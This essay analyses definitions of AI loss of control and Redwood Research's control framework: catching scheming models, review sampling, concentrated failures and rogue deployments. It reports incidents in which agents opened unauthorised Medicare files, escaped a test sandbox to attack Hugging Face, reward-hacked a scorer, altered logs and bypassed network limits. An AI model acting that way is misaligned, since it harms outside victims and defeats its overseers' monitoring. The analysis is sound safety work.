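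Selection also affects the top of the graph. Stix and colleagues point out that the harm from extinction is easy to quantify, so extinction scenarios were more likely to be included. They left out the slow disempowerment of humanity because its outcome was too uncertain. They also don't estimate likelihood, so finding eight bounded scenarios and four strict ones doesn't mean the bounded kind is twice as likely.

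The most important limitation for a developer is that economic damage can come late. On the day a model's weights leave the company, the damage may be close to zero, and the event would count as a deviation by this measure. Stix and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call loss of control a "creeping problem", in which the moment when control was lost may be hard to identify. They also think some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Their three degrees work well for describing an incident once it is over but are much less useful while it is still going on, which is when a developer would need the stand-ins.

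### What public bodies and legislators count

Legislators and expert groups have written their own definitions of loss of control, which differ on whether disobedience is enough, whether someone has to be harmed, and whether control has to be impossible to regain.

Disobedience alone most clearly counts as losing control under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. Stix and colleagues quote its definition, which lists seven kinds of behaviour, including deviating from rules set by the people who designed or operate the system and operating beyond the scope those people intended. The last is behaving "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". On the most natural reading, the words about harm apply only to that last item, so any of the other six is enough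 without harm. An agent that booked a flight on the wrong day against clear instructions would then have produced a loss-of-control scenario. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of such scenarios, and the senators presumably did not mean to include errors this minor.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a similar problem. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as Stix and colleagues quote it. Under that wording, a user whose coding agent deletes a database has, in a sense, lost the ability to direct it reliably.

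Stix and colleagues argue that the Code should be read more narrowly. They note that none of the scenarios they plotted is that small, which is weak evidence, for the reasons already given. Their better argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a *systemic risk*, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One deleted database meets neither condition.

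California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, focuses on the harm that loss of control causes. One kind of "critical safety incident" under the law is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't define loss of control. It requires the state to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but doesn't require a review of what loss of control means.

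SB 53 applies the same condition to stolen weights. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal from the company, counts under that heading only if it results in death or bodily injury. Weight theft is useful as a stand-in because it can happen before anybody is hurt. The condition removes this advantage, since a company could lose the weights of its best model and owe California no report under that heading until somebody was injured or killed.

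Another part of the law partly makes up for this by requiring a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. The rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model could cause such an incident by evading the control of its developer or user, among other ways. The rule covers something close to what control researchers worry about, since it doesn't require anyone to have been injured, but it would not cover a person who stole the model's weights or a model that got its weights out without deceiving anyone.

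RAND, an American research organisation, uses a definition between these two approaches. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), loss of control requires that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and that this failure leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Something must go wrong as a result of the failure, but it need only be potentially catastrophic.

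The remaining definitions depend on whether people can regain control. In 2025, the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda agreed by an international group of researchers, described advanced AI systems such as AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps the condition about regaining control but drops the reference to AGI. It also states that people can lose control passively, by giving it up.

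The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, used nearly the same words. Stix and colleagues noticed that "no clear path" left it uncertain whether a very difficult and expensive recovery would count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes such cases, defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The report distinguishes these scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in ways nobody intended, and mainly considers scenarios in which an AI actively undermines oversight.

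*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording and bases its incident response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, because people might instead be stuck indefinitely with a future that is merely worse than it could have been.

Here people never regain control, although the harm may be moderate, whereas in the case of the deleted archive they regain control within minutes but never repair the harm. A definition based only on regaining control would exclude the archive case. The term "unrecoverable harm" avoids this problem because it refers to the harm as well as to the AI.

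The answers in this table are the author's own readings of the definitions.

| Definition | Is disobedience enough? | Is harm needed? | Must control be impossible to regain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | No, "extremely costly" is enough |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Yes if read literally, but probably not as a systemic risk | Not in the definition, but a systemic risk needs a significant impact on the EU market | No |
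| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, death or bodily injury | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Only for the last item on its list | No |
| RAND's report by Somani and colleagues | No | Yes, consequences that could be catastrophic | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | Nearly, since there must be no clear path back |

None of the six requires that control be strictly impossible to regain. A developer that counted only unrecoverable harm as loss of control would therefore set a later threshold than any of them.

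Most of these definitions also treat loss of control as an event, whereas the control property concerns what a model could bring about. A model could disobey an instruction every day, which would be loss of control under the senators' bill, and still count as controlled as long as none of its disobedience could lead to an outcome the developer had called unacceptable.

### The Medicare portal case

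On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

The classifications below are the author's own and are based on the assumptions that nobody had authorised the agent to open the files, that OpenAI could stop the agent at any time, and that the access caused no injury or large financial loss. They could change if any of these assumptions are wrong.

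The incident counts as loss of control under the natural reading of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the agent operated beyond the scope its operators intended. The incident would also qualify under a literal reading of the EU Code, since OpenAI evidently could not direct the agent reliably. It would probably not qualify under the narrower reading of the Code, because files on an Australian government portal have little to do with the EU market.

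The incident does not count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or either edition of the Singapore Consensus, because OpenAI could regain control by stopping the agent. RAND's definition is harder to apply, because human oversight failed to constrain the agent, but reading files on a health insurance portal is not "potentially catastrophic" in any ordinary sense. It might be if the files contained a way into systems that hospitals depend on.

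The incident injured no one, so it would not count under SB 53 as loss of control causing injury. It could otherwise count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Even then, the law's reporting provisions would have required OpenAI to tell the authorities in California, but not the Australian government. Under Apollo's scheme, the incident would be a deviation unless it turned out to have cost more than about $1.4 billion.

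One definition clearly covers the incident, another covers it if read literally, and the rest probably leave it out. Most people would accept that nothing catastrophic happened, and a definition designed for catastrophes should exclude it. But none of the definitions accounts for how long the affected party went without knowing about it.

The delay affects whether people can recover. If the files contained login details, for example, the Australian government could have changed them in June, but for 84 days it didn't know it needed to. The harm from an unauthorised disclosure can keep growing until the people who could limit it find out, even if the AI that caused the disclosure stopped on the first day.

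*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. By this definition, OpenAI lost control at a low level, over which files its agent opened, but kept it at a higher level if it could stop the agent. The Australian government never had any control over the agent, but it still lost some control in June because it failed to achieve its goal of keeping the files private. This is true whether or not OpenAI could stop the agent.

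Irreversibility alone is a poor test. Nobody can undo the agent having opened the files, but the same is true of many trivial events. A test for unrecoverable harm also has to set a level of severity, so the developer's choice of which outcomes are "unacceptable" still matters.

### Drawing the line early or late

The argument for an early threshold for loss of control is that people can apply it without predicting the future. They can usually tell within hours that an agent did something it had no permission to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets such a threshold, treating control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) goes further and accepts that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is "technically" a loss-of-control event.

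The trouble is the number of false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something unauthorised in one task out of every 10,000. That is 100 incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. If one incident a year were the start of a real disaster, any given alarm would have a 1 in 36,500 chance of being that one.

The alarms are still useful. If catching the important one early would prevent a $1 billion loss, the company can justify spending up to $1 billion / 36,500, or about $27,000, on investigating each alarm. It should therefore have somebody look into every one, but it should not stop all its agents each time if stopping them for a day costs $5 million.

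The calculation is different for a stand-in such as a rogue deployment. If one in ten rogue deployments would lead to the same $1 billion loss, it is worth spending up to $100 million to respond to an alarm, and stopping the agents is clearly worth it. These numbers are also invented, and $1 billion would be far too low for harm that threatened humanity. A larger loss would justify a stronger response to both kinds of alarm, but the ratio between the two responses would stay the same. A company that called both "loss of control" would tend to respond too strongly to one or too weakly to the other.

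This arithmetic also leaves out that people stop taking alarms seriously when false ones are frequent. Officials who had read 36,500 reports about agents opening the wrong files might not read the next one carefully. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition will lead to "crying wolf", and that policymakers will come to see loss of control itself as a remote and speculative threat.

Drawing the line late avoids these problems but creates a worse one. If control counts as lost only when recovery is impossible, nobody can do anything about the loss once it is identified. People may not even be able to identify it at the time, since those still trying to recover do not know that they will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general version of this problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt useless or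 harmful measures, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

One option is to grade loss of control on a scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes warning levels, which run from 0 to 5 according to *Signals in the Noise*. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures do not work, and few ways remain to contain the harm. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases, which would give people time to respond at the lower levels. They would have much less time if a model could do great harm in a few actions.

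Grading losses of control by severity is better than drawing a single line, because some responses are much more disruptive than others. Any unauthorised action justifies recording what happened and telling the people affected, which takes little effort. A rogue deployment or the loss of a model's weights justifies stopping everything, even though the situation may turn out to have been recoverable. Unrecoverable harm is useless as an alarm, because once it has happened it is too late to recover. It still belongs in the definition of control, because a developer can design safety measures to prevent it long before it happens.

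If Australia's government could have chosen OpenAI's reporting threshold in June, it would surely have chosen the earliest one. OpenAI, which would have had to send many more notices, most of them about nothing important, had different incentives. Developers currently make many of these choices themselves, and a false alarm affects them more directly than a late warning to somebody else does.

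## Why catching a scheming model counts as success

A model can attack its developer and still count as controlled. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who introduced the control property in a 2024 essay for Redwood Research, say developers should aim to ensure that a scheming model causes no catastrophe before they catch it. A team testing its safety measures should therefore count catching the model as a success, even if it had already begun to act.

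Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*, by the same authors, defends this rule and uses invented test results to show how much it allows. The team catches the scheming model before deployment in 30% of cases and during deployment in 60%. In another 9.5%, the model neither succeeds nor gets caught, and in the last 0.5% it escapes. ("Escape" is the paper's shorthand for several kinds of harm that are difficult to reverse, such as a model copying out its own weights.) Under the rule, the safety measures work in 99.5% of cases, but in most of those the company deploys the scheming model before catching it.

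The rule makes a huge difference to estimates of risk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast, Shlegeris imagines a company using a model in 100 different settings. In each one, an attack would have a 10% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of ending in a catch. If the model could keep attacking after each catch, it would almost certainly succeed somewhere, since

1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

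If the first catch ends the danger, only the first attack matters, and the chance of disaster stays at 10%. The safety measures are equally good in both cases, so the difference in risk depends entirely on what happens after the catch.

### From a catch to a halt

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that catching a scheming model gives the developer evidence of serious misalignment, that this evidence makes a halt much more likely, and that a halt removes the danger. Each step relies on an assumption that could be false.

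They define a catch as finding situations in which the model demonstrably takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for opportunities to take them. The model has to be the one the developer uses or plans to use, because the developer would learn less from a similar model trained for research. They also want the developer to be extremely confident, which would probably require a huge investigation while the model is temporarily shut down.

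This assumes that a model cannot escape without doing something clearly deliberate. The authors think developers can probably ensure this for attacks that involve only a few actions. When harm comes from many small actions, there may be no single action that proves that the model is scheming.

The next step assumes that the developer is willing to stop and can do so quickly. Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend committing in advance to a "catch-then-shut-down" plan, because many people with a stake in the model would oppose a shutdown when the time came. For example, customers' contracts might penalise the developer if the model became unavailable, so Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest adding a clause that lets the developer switch the model off after evidence of an escape attempt.

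The final step assumes that the company can find and stop every copy of the model, and that nobody else is running an equally dangerous one. If the weights have already left the company, or a competitor has a similar model, stopping the company's copies removes only part of the danger.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that a company with such a plan could still reasonably deploy the model if it thinks scheming is unlikely, perhaps because new evidence has lowered its estimate from 25% to 10%. The plan could also be a compromise between people who disagree about the risk.

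The rule also made more sense when Redwood Research first proposed it. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris says the group began this research in mid-2023, when there seemed to be an appetite for regulation. It was plausible then that a company would have to make two arguments before deploying a model, that it was aligned and that it was controlled. Catching the model trying to escape would disprove the alignment argument, so the company would have to stop using the model. Shlegeris now puts less weight on this scenario because he thinks companies are less likely to produce reliable safety arguments at all.

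### How convincing a catch would be

Redwood Research's essay on catching acknowledges that even a clear catch would not prove that a model was scheming, because the model might have done something terrible on purpose for another reason. The essay adds that the other plausible reasons are also quite worrying. That is a good reason for the developer to stop, but anybody who wants to carry on could still offer one of them as an alternative explanation.

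Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that if he already thought there was a 30% chance that a model was misaligned, catching it scheming would raise his estimate only about threefold. Someone who had put the chance at one in a thousand should change their mind much more, but he thinks such people would probably remain quite sceptical and dismiss the incident as one of the strange things AIs sometimes do.

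He also thinks observed behaviour has advantages over other evidence of scheming. Other evidence might be that similar models turned out to be schemers, or that the model behaved badly after researchers altered its internal state. A record of what the model did in normal use is easier for outsiders to understand and harder to dismiss. Catching a model scheming therefore gives a developer about the best evidence it could hope for, although that evidence may still fail to persuade the people who most need persuading.

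### Patching and carrying on

A developer might be fully convinced that its model is scheming and still keep using it. Shlegeris writes in Redwood Research's later essay that it seems "kind of unlikely" that companies would simply give up a model after catching it. A responsible company might keep using a known schemer because it needed the model's help to reduce an even greater danger from other AIs, and a less responsible company might do so without a good reason.

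The most reassuring reply, from the essay on catching, is that developers can learn from each failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 99% chance of being caught and a 1% chance of succeeding. If nothing changed after a catch, a model that made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer could halve the chance of success after every catch, that total would fall to about 2%. The improvement has to be large, though, because the total would still be about 9.5% if each catch reduced the chance of success by only a tenth.

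In another example, a company becomes safer by discovering that its model is a schemer. At first, there is a 25% chance that the model is scheming and a 10% chance that it will escape if it is, so the overall risk of escape is 2.5%. The company then catches the model and becomes certain that it is scheming. It also finds that several independent defences stopped the attempt, and it strengthens them, which brings the overall risk down to 2%. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a company that caught its model on a Tuesday might plausibly feel safer on Wednesday than on Monday.

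The paper calls this an optimistic story, and the company could instead discover that the attack had nearly worked. It also warns that a scheming model might stage clumsy attacks so that its developer becomes overconfident.

Counting a catch as success leaves out half of the escape risk in their example. Before any catch, they give a scheming model a 5% chance of escaping without being caught first and a 10% chance of escaping at all. The other 5% is the chance that the model escapes after a catch that a control evaluation would have recorded as a success.

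Shlegeris estimates that if a company kept using a known schemer with mostly the same safety measures, and learned from each attempt it caught, it would take on one to five times the risk it had already run. He thinks only desperate circumstances would justify this. In his view, a reasonable company should at least disclose what it found and stop nearly all use of every model about as capable or more capable. It should bring any of them back only if an independent group of experts believes that this is the best way to reduce risk. He guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't be this responsible.

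### Competitors

A company that stops might also lose its lead to a less careful rival. When 80,000 Hours asked what would happen after a company caught its model scheming, Shlegeris said a rival determined to race ahead could claim the company had rigged the result. It is very easy to train a model to sometimes try to escape, and basically impossible to prove that nobody did. The rival could say that the company rigged it to get the government to restrict everyone, or that one alarmed employee had acted alone.

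Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope that clear evidence of a catastrophic attempt would make international cooperation or strict national rules more likely. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* considers a related response, in which developers pause together if one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Rivals can test their own models for the same capabilities, but evidence of an escape attempt may exist only in the records of the company that caught it, so rivals would have to trust those records or send someone to inspect them.

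Outside investigators with access to the training data could help answer an accusation of rigging, but they would need that access before the dispute began. Without it, one company catching its model scheming seems unlikely to stop its competitors. Counting a catch as success is still useful for comparing safety measures, because a company that never catches its model has no chance to respond, but it is much less useful for predicting that the danger will end.

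### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and gained access to internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and the main model was an internal one it did not intend to release.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives this sequence of events:

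| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent posting on an improvised message board and notices internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test, but advise that the test does not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that somebody has gained administrator access to an internal service, and take it offline |
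| 7 July | The tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert draws OpenAI's attention to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins shutting down the tests |

Whether this counts as a success under the control rule depends on which outcomes OpenAI had to prevent. OpenAI eventually caught the agents, and there was no catastrophe in the ordinary sense. But Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave a model hacking its developer's datacentre as an example of an unacceptable outcome, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. By that standard, OpenAI's measures failed because it caught the agents only after the harm had happened.

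The incident provides less evidence about the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In its own preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the same kind of test. However, the isolation around the tests was also a safety measure, and it failed.

#### The victim noticed first

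Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack after its investigators found some Hugging Face login credentials and contacted the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI therefore relied partly on another company's security work to understand what its agents had done, and a victim with a weaker security team might not have noticed the attack.

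OpenAI's discovery came too late to stop the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

#### OpenAI had evidence and carried on

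The events before the attack show a developer patching a problem and continuing. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found an administrator-level compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and reported one to the software's maker. The tests resumed two days later, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

This was a reasonable response to an ordinary security fault. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

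The argument for counting a catch as success assumes that developers recognise what misbehaviour shows about a model as soon as they detect it. OpenAI staff detected misbehaviour in May and June, but the company did not treat it as evidence about the model until after the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company eventually judged the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. An evaluation that counted the 27 June alert as a catch would have recorded a success two weeks before the attack.

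#### The motive was probably not scheming

METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents had quickly found a way to produce answers to their test, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Early accounts said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's report still describes them as looking for solutions online. It calls this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

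Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and unethical. According to METR, they joined in because they thought the research would help other agents cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

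Agents had altered parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR's team examined, though the changes investigators saw were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

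The agents sought access mainly to pass a test, so their behaviour is closer to the fitness-seeking that Mallen describes and doesn't fit classic scheming. The incident therefore can't show how a developer would respond to catching a schemer, but it does suggest that catching one could be difficult. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI still took until 20 July to connect its agents to the attack. A model trying to hide from its developer would presumably have produced much less activity to detect.

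The evidence about motive also has limits. METR's two investigators and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and had the right to redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they could not question the main model. Their work did not cover whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their reading is the best available, but a determined skeptic could still dispute it.

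### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI halted the models once it understood the evidence. The company reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI's staff could shut these models down themselves, but they still took nine days from identifying the agents to stop the last known version.

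Other models continued to run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size as the main model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack by Greenblatt's estimate. GPT-5.6 remained on sale with its normal safeguards, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

In August OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training for models it planned to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. One of the models that had gained access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, although OpenAI says it was a distinct model with different later training.

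OpenAI paused work again after an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The pause covered other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

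These decisions are evidence that a company will give up some speed after catching its models misbehaving, but weaker evidence that it will stop because of what the misbehaviour reveals about the model. The alert in June did not lead to a halt, and the discovery on 5 July interrupted the tests for about two days. The long pauses came only after an attack on another company had become public. OpenAI may have been responding to the seriousness of the attack, the publicity or a better understanding of the risk, and one case is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

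The September pause is more encouraging, because contacting a chatbot is a much smaller breach than attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI may have learned to act on earlier signs. But even this is uncertain, because the Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

None of the pauses met the minimum that Shlegeris proposed for a company that catches a production model scheming. OpenAI had not caught one, so it did not break his rule, but its pauses show that a real halt can fall far short of the one the control argument relies on. OpenAI disclosed the incident and invited outside investigators, but it kept similar models in use. It also said it would resume training after the September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the company to judge for itself when the danger had passed.

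## Concentrated failures: great harm from a few actions

Catching a scheming model protects its developer only if it happens before the model does harm. A *concentrated failure*, also called a *high-stakes failure*, is serious harm that a model causes with few actions or in a short time, which leaves little chance of catching it first.

The actions that matter here are unacceptable even if the model takes them very rarely and otherwise does what its developer wants. A model can write one bad paragraph in every 100,000 tasks and still be an excellent writer, but if it copied its weights out of the company at that rate while carrying out a million tasks a day, it would do so ten times a day.

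Careful review would help prevent concentrated failures, but a company would gain little from using a model to write code if people had to check every line. A developer can instead have people review a random sample of the model's actions, such as 2%. This works well against a model that misbehaves often. It can fail if the model takes so few bad actions that reviewers never see one, or if the harm is complete before they finish.

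### When reviewers never see the action

The chance of catching at least one bad action is

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ

where s is the share of actions that people review, d is the probability that a reviewer recognises a bad action, and n is the number of bad actions the harm requires. Any one bad action has a probability sd of being both in the sample and recognised, so (1 − sd)ⁿ is the probability that all of them get through. The formula assumes that the actions are independent.

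This table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they see (d = 1):

| Bad actions required | Chance of a catch if people review 2% of actions | Share people must review for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

A 2% sample is a decent defence against harm that takes a hundred actions, but almost useless against harm that takes one.

Real reviewers also miss some of the bad actions they look at. Suppose they review a fifth of the model's actions and recognise a quarter of the bad ones in that sample. If the harm takes ten bad actions, they have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. That chance would rise to 89% if they recognised every bad action in the sample, or to 94% if they reviewed every action but still recognised only a quarter of the bad ones. Either improvement would probably prevent the harm, so a failure would be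 due to both the small sample and the weak reviewing.

If the harm took only one action, reviewers would start with a 5% chance of catching it. Recognizing every bad action they reviewed would alone raise that to 20%, and reviewing every action would alone raise it to 25%. The developer would need both to be safe, because if reviewers missed the first bad action, there would be no second one to catch.

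These numbers can be too optimistic because they assume independence. Suppose instead that the one-in-four figure is the chance that the reviewers understand this kind of attack at all, and that otherwise they will never recognise it. The chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions is then 22% instead of 40%, and it can't exceed 25% however many bad actions the model takes. Some problems are also visible only when a reviewer looks at two actions together.

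A developer can improve on random sampling by choosing which actions people review. Suppose an automated monitor scores every action, and people review the 2% that look most suspicious. If half of all dangerous actions fall in that 2%, the chance that a reviewer sees any given dangerous action rises from 2% to 50%, with no extra human work. In his Redwood Research essay on threats, Greenblatt says that finding the few actions most worth reviewing is particularly important for security breaches, and less so for other threats.

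The developer can also increase n, the number of bad actions the model must take to cause great harm. If a model needs permission from two separate systems to do something dangerous, it may have to take ten bad actions instead of one. Limits on access therefore give reviewers more chances to catch the model, even if it eventually gets around those limits.

Strict privacy guarantees can remove those chances. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* warns that they could stop a company from taking advantage of the fact that most catastrophes require many actions. If nobody may look at a customer's sessions, s is zero for those sessions, and so is the chance of catching anything by review.

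### When reviewers finish too late

The formula doesn't include time. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each take one bad action within ten minutes. A 2% sample would send about 20 of those actions to reviewers, and the chance of the sample missing all of them is about two in a billion. But if the harm is complete after an hour and each review takes two hours, the reviewers will find the bad actions too late to prevent it.

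Because a few actions can cause great harm, Greenblatt and Shlegeris write in their 2024 essay for Redwood Research that reliable oversight is not enough for control if it is expensive and slow. They expect developers to also need fast, cheap automated monitoring that can refer an action to a more careful reviewer before the model continues.

Making the model wait for a review after every action would solve the timing problem, but an agent that takes 1,000 actions would spend almost a week waiting if each review took ten minutes. Greenblatt instead proposes that the developer sometimes block suspicious-looking actions until somebody has reviewed them. This adds another reason to review quickly, since every blocked action may be holding up an important project. Where nothing very bad can happen quickly, he thinks the developer can review the model's actions later and let it carry on in the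 meantime.

How fast a review has to be also depends on what it is supposed to decide. A company might have an automated check that takes seconds, a five-minute review by one person, a two-day review by a team, and an investigation that lasts months. The five-minute review might make somebody suspicious without making anyone confident enough to shut down the company's models. If the harm is complete by the next day, the two-day review comes too late, even though the company had a warning.

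Confirming that a model is scheming could take much longer than that. A company could reduce the danger by pausing its untrusted models whenever its monitors flag far more actions than usual. A pause of a few hours requires much less evidence to justify than a permanent halt, and it gives the slower reviewers time to finish.

### What a good record can show

Some actions do their damage as soon as they take effect, so even an instant review afterwards would be too late to prevent it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes this problem for developers who judge an AI's actions by measuring the results. They have to run an action before they can measure its results, which isn't safe if the action might be extremely dangerous. The paper suggests having an AI predict the measurements, so that a reviewer could reject the action before it runs. Safety would then depend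 on whether the predictions are reliable and whether the developer can detect an AI that tampers with the measurements.

The control property has to hold even if a model's most dangerous strategy is a single action that causes great harm. If the harm would be unrecoverable, the developer has to prevent it before the action takes effect. The developer can block the action until someone has reviewed it, or withhold the access the model would need.

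A long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about actions like these. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen actions, recognise any bad ones they see, and find none. A model that misbehaved in 3 of every 10,000 actions would still have about a 5% chance of producing a clean sample. If the company's agents take a million actions a day, that rate would mean 300 bad actions a day.

This calculation also understates the developer's difficulty, because it assumes that the model will keep behaving as it has so far. A scheming model may have done nothing wrong only because it had no good opportunity. Even a perfect review of its whole history would then find no bad actions, and the developer could not learn from it what the model will do when an opportunity comes. Control evaluations avoid this problem because they don't rely on the model's average behaviour.

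The developer also has to count attempts that fail without anybody noticing. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 9% chance of being caught and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed, and the first catch ends the danger. A model that keeps trying will eventually either succeed or be caught, and its chance of succeeding first is

1% / (1% + 9%) = 10%

This is ten times its chance on a single attempt. An unnoticed failure does no harm by itself, but it leaves the model free to try again. An evaluation that measured only how often a single attempt succeeded would therefore make the developer look much safer than it was. In this example, doubling the chance of catching an attempt or halving the chance that it succeeds would reduce the risk by the same amount, to about 5%.

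### Why security breaches are the typical case

Greenblatt thinks measures against concentrated failures are most relevant to breaches of an AI company's internal security. A model might be able to break an important security rule in a few actions, perhaps during a single routine task. Most other threats he considers, such as sabotaging research or manipulating people, would usually require many harmful actions.

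In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris argues that causing a catastrophe directly is hard because gaining power on a global scale takes a great deal of work. A model would need to take either a few actions far beyond human ability or a large number of more ordinary ones. He expects the first AIs that transform the economy or research to need the large number, which would give safety measures many chances to catch them.

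Starting a rogue deployment (a running copy outside the safety measures) could be much simpler, especially for a model whose job already gives it access to its own weights. The copy could then take the many further actions that a catastrophe probably requires, with nobody reviewing them. In the formula, the few actions that create a rogue deployment reduce s to zero for all the actions that follow. This is why Shlegeris distinguishes an *instrumental* catastrophe, in which the developer loses control of the situation, from the *terminal* catastrophe that it makes likely.

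Shlegeris concludes that a company should make two arguments for its safety: that the model will not directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and that no rogue deployment will begin during that time. People often leave the second argument to the security team, but he thinks safety researchers should consider it their problem too, since a scheming model's best strategy would quite likely involve a rogue deployment.

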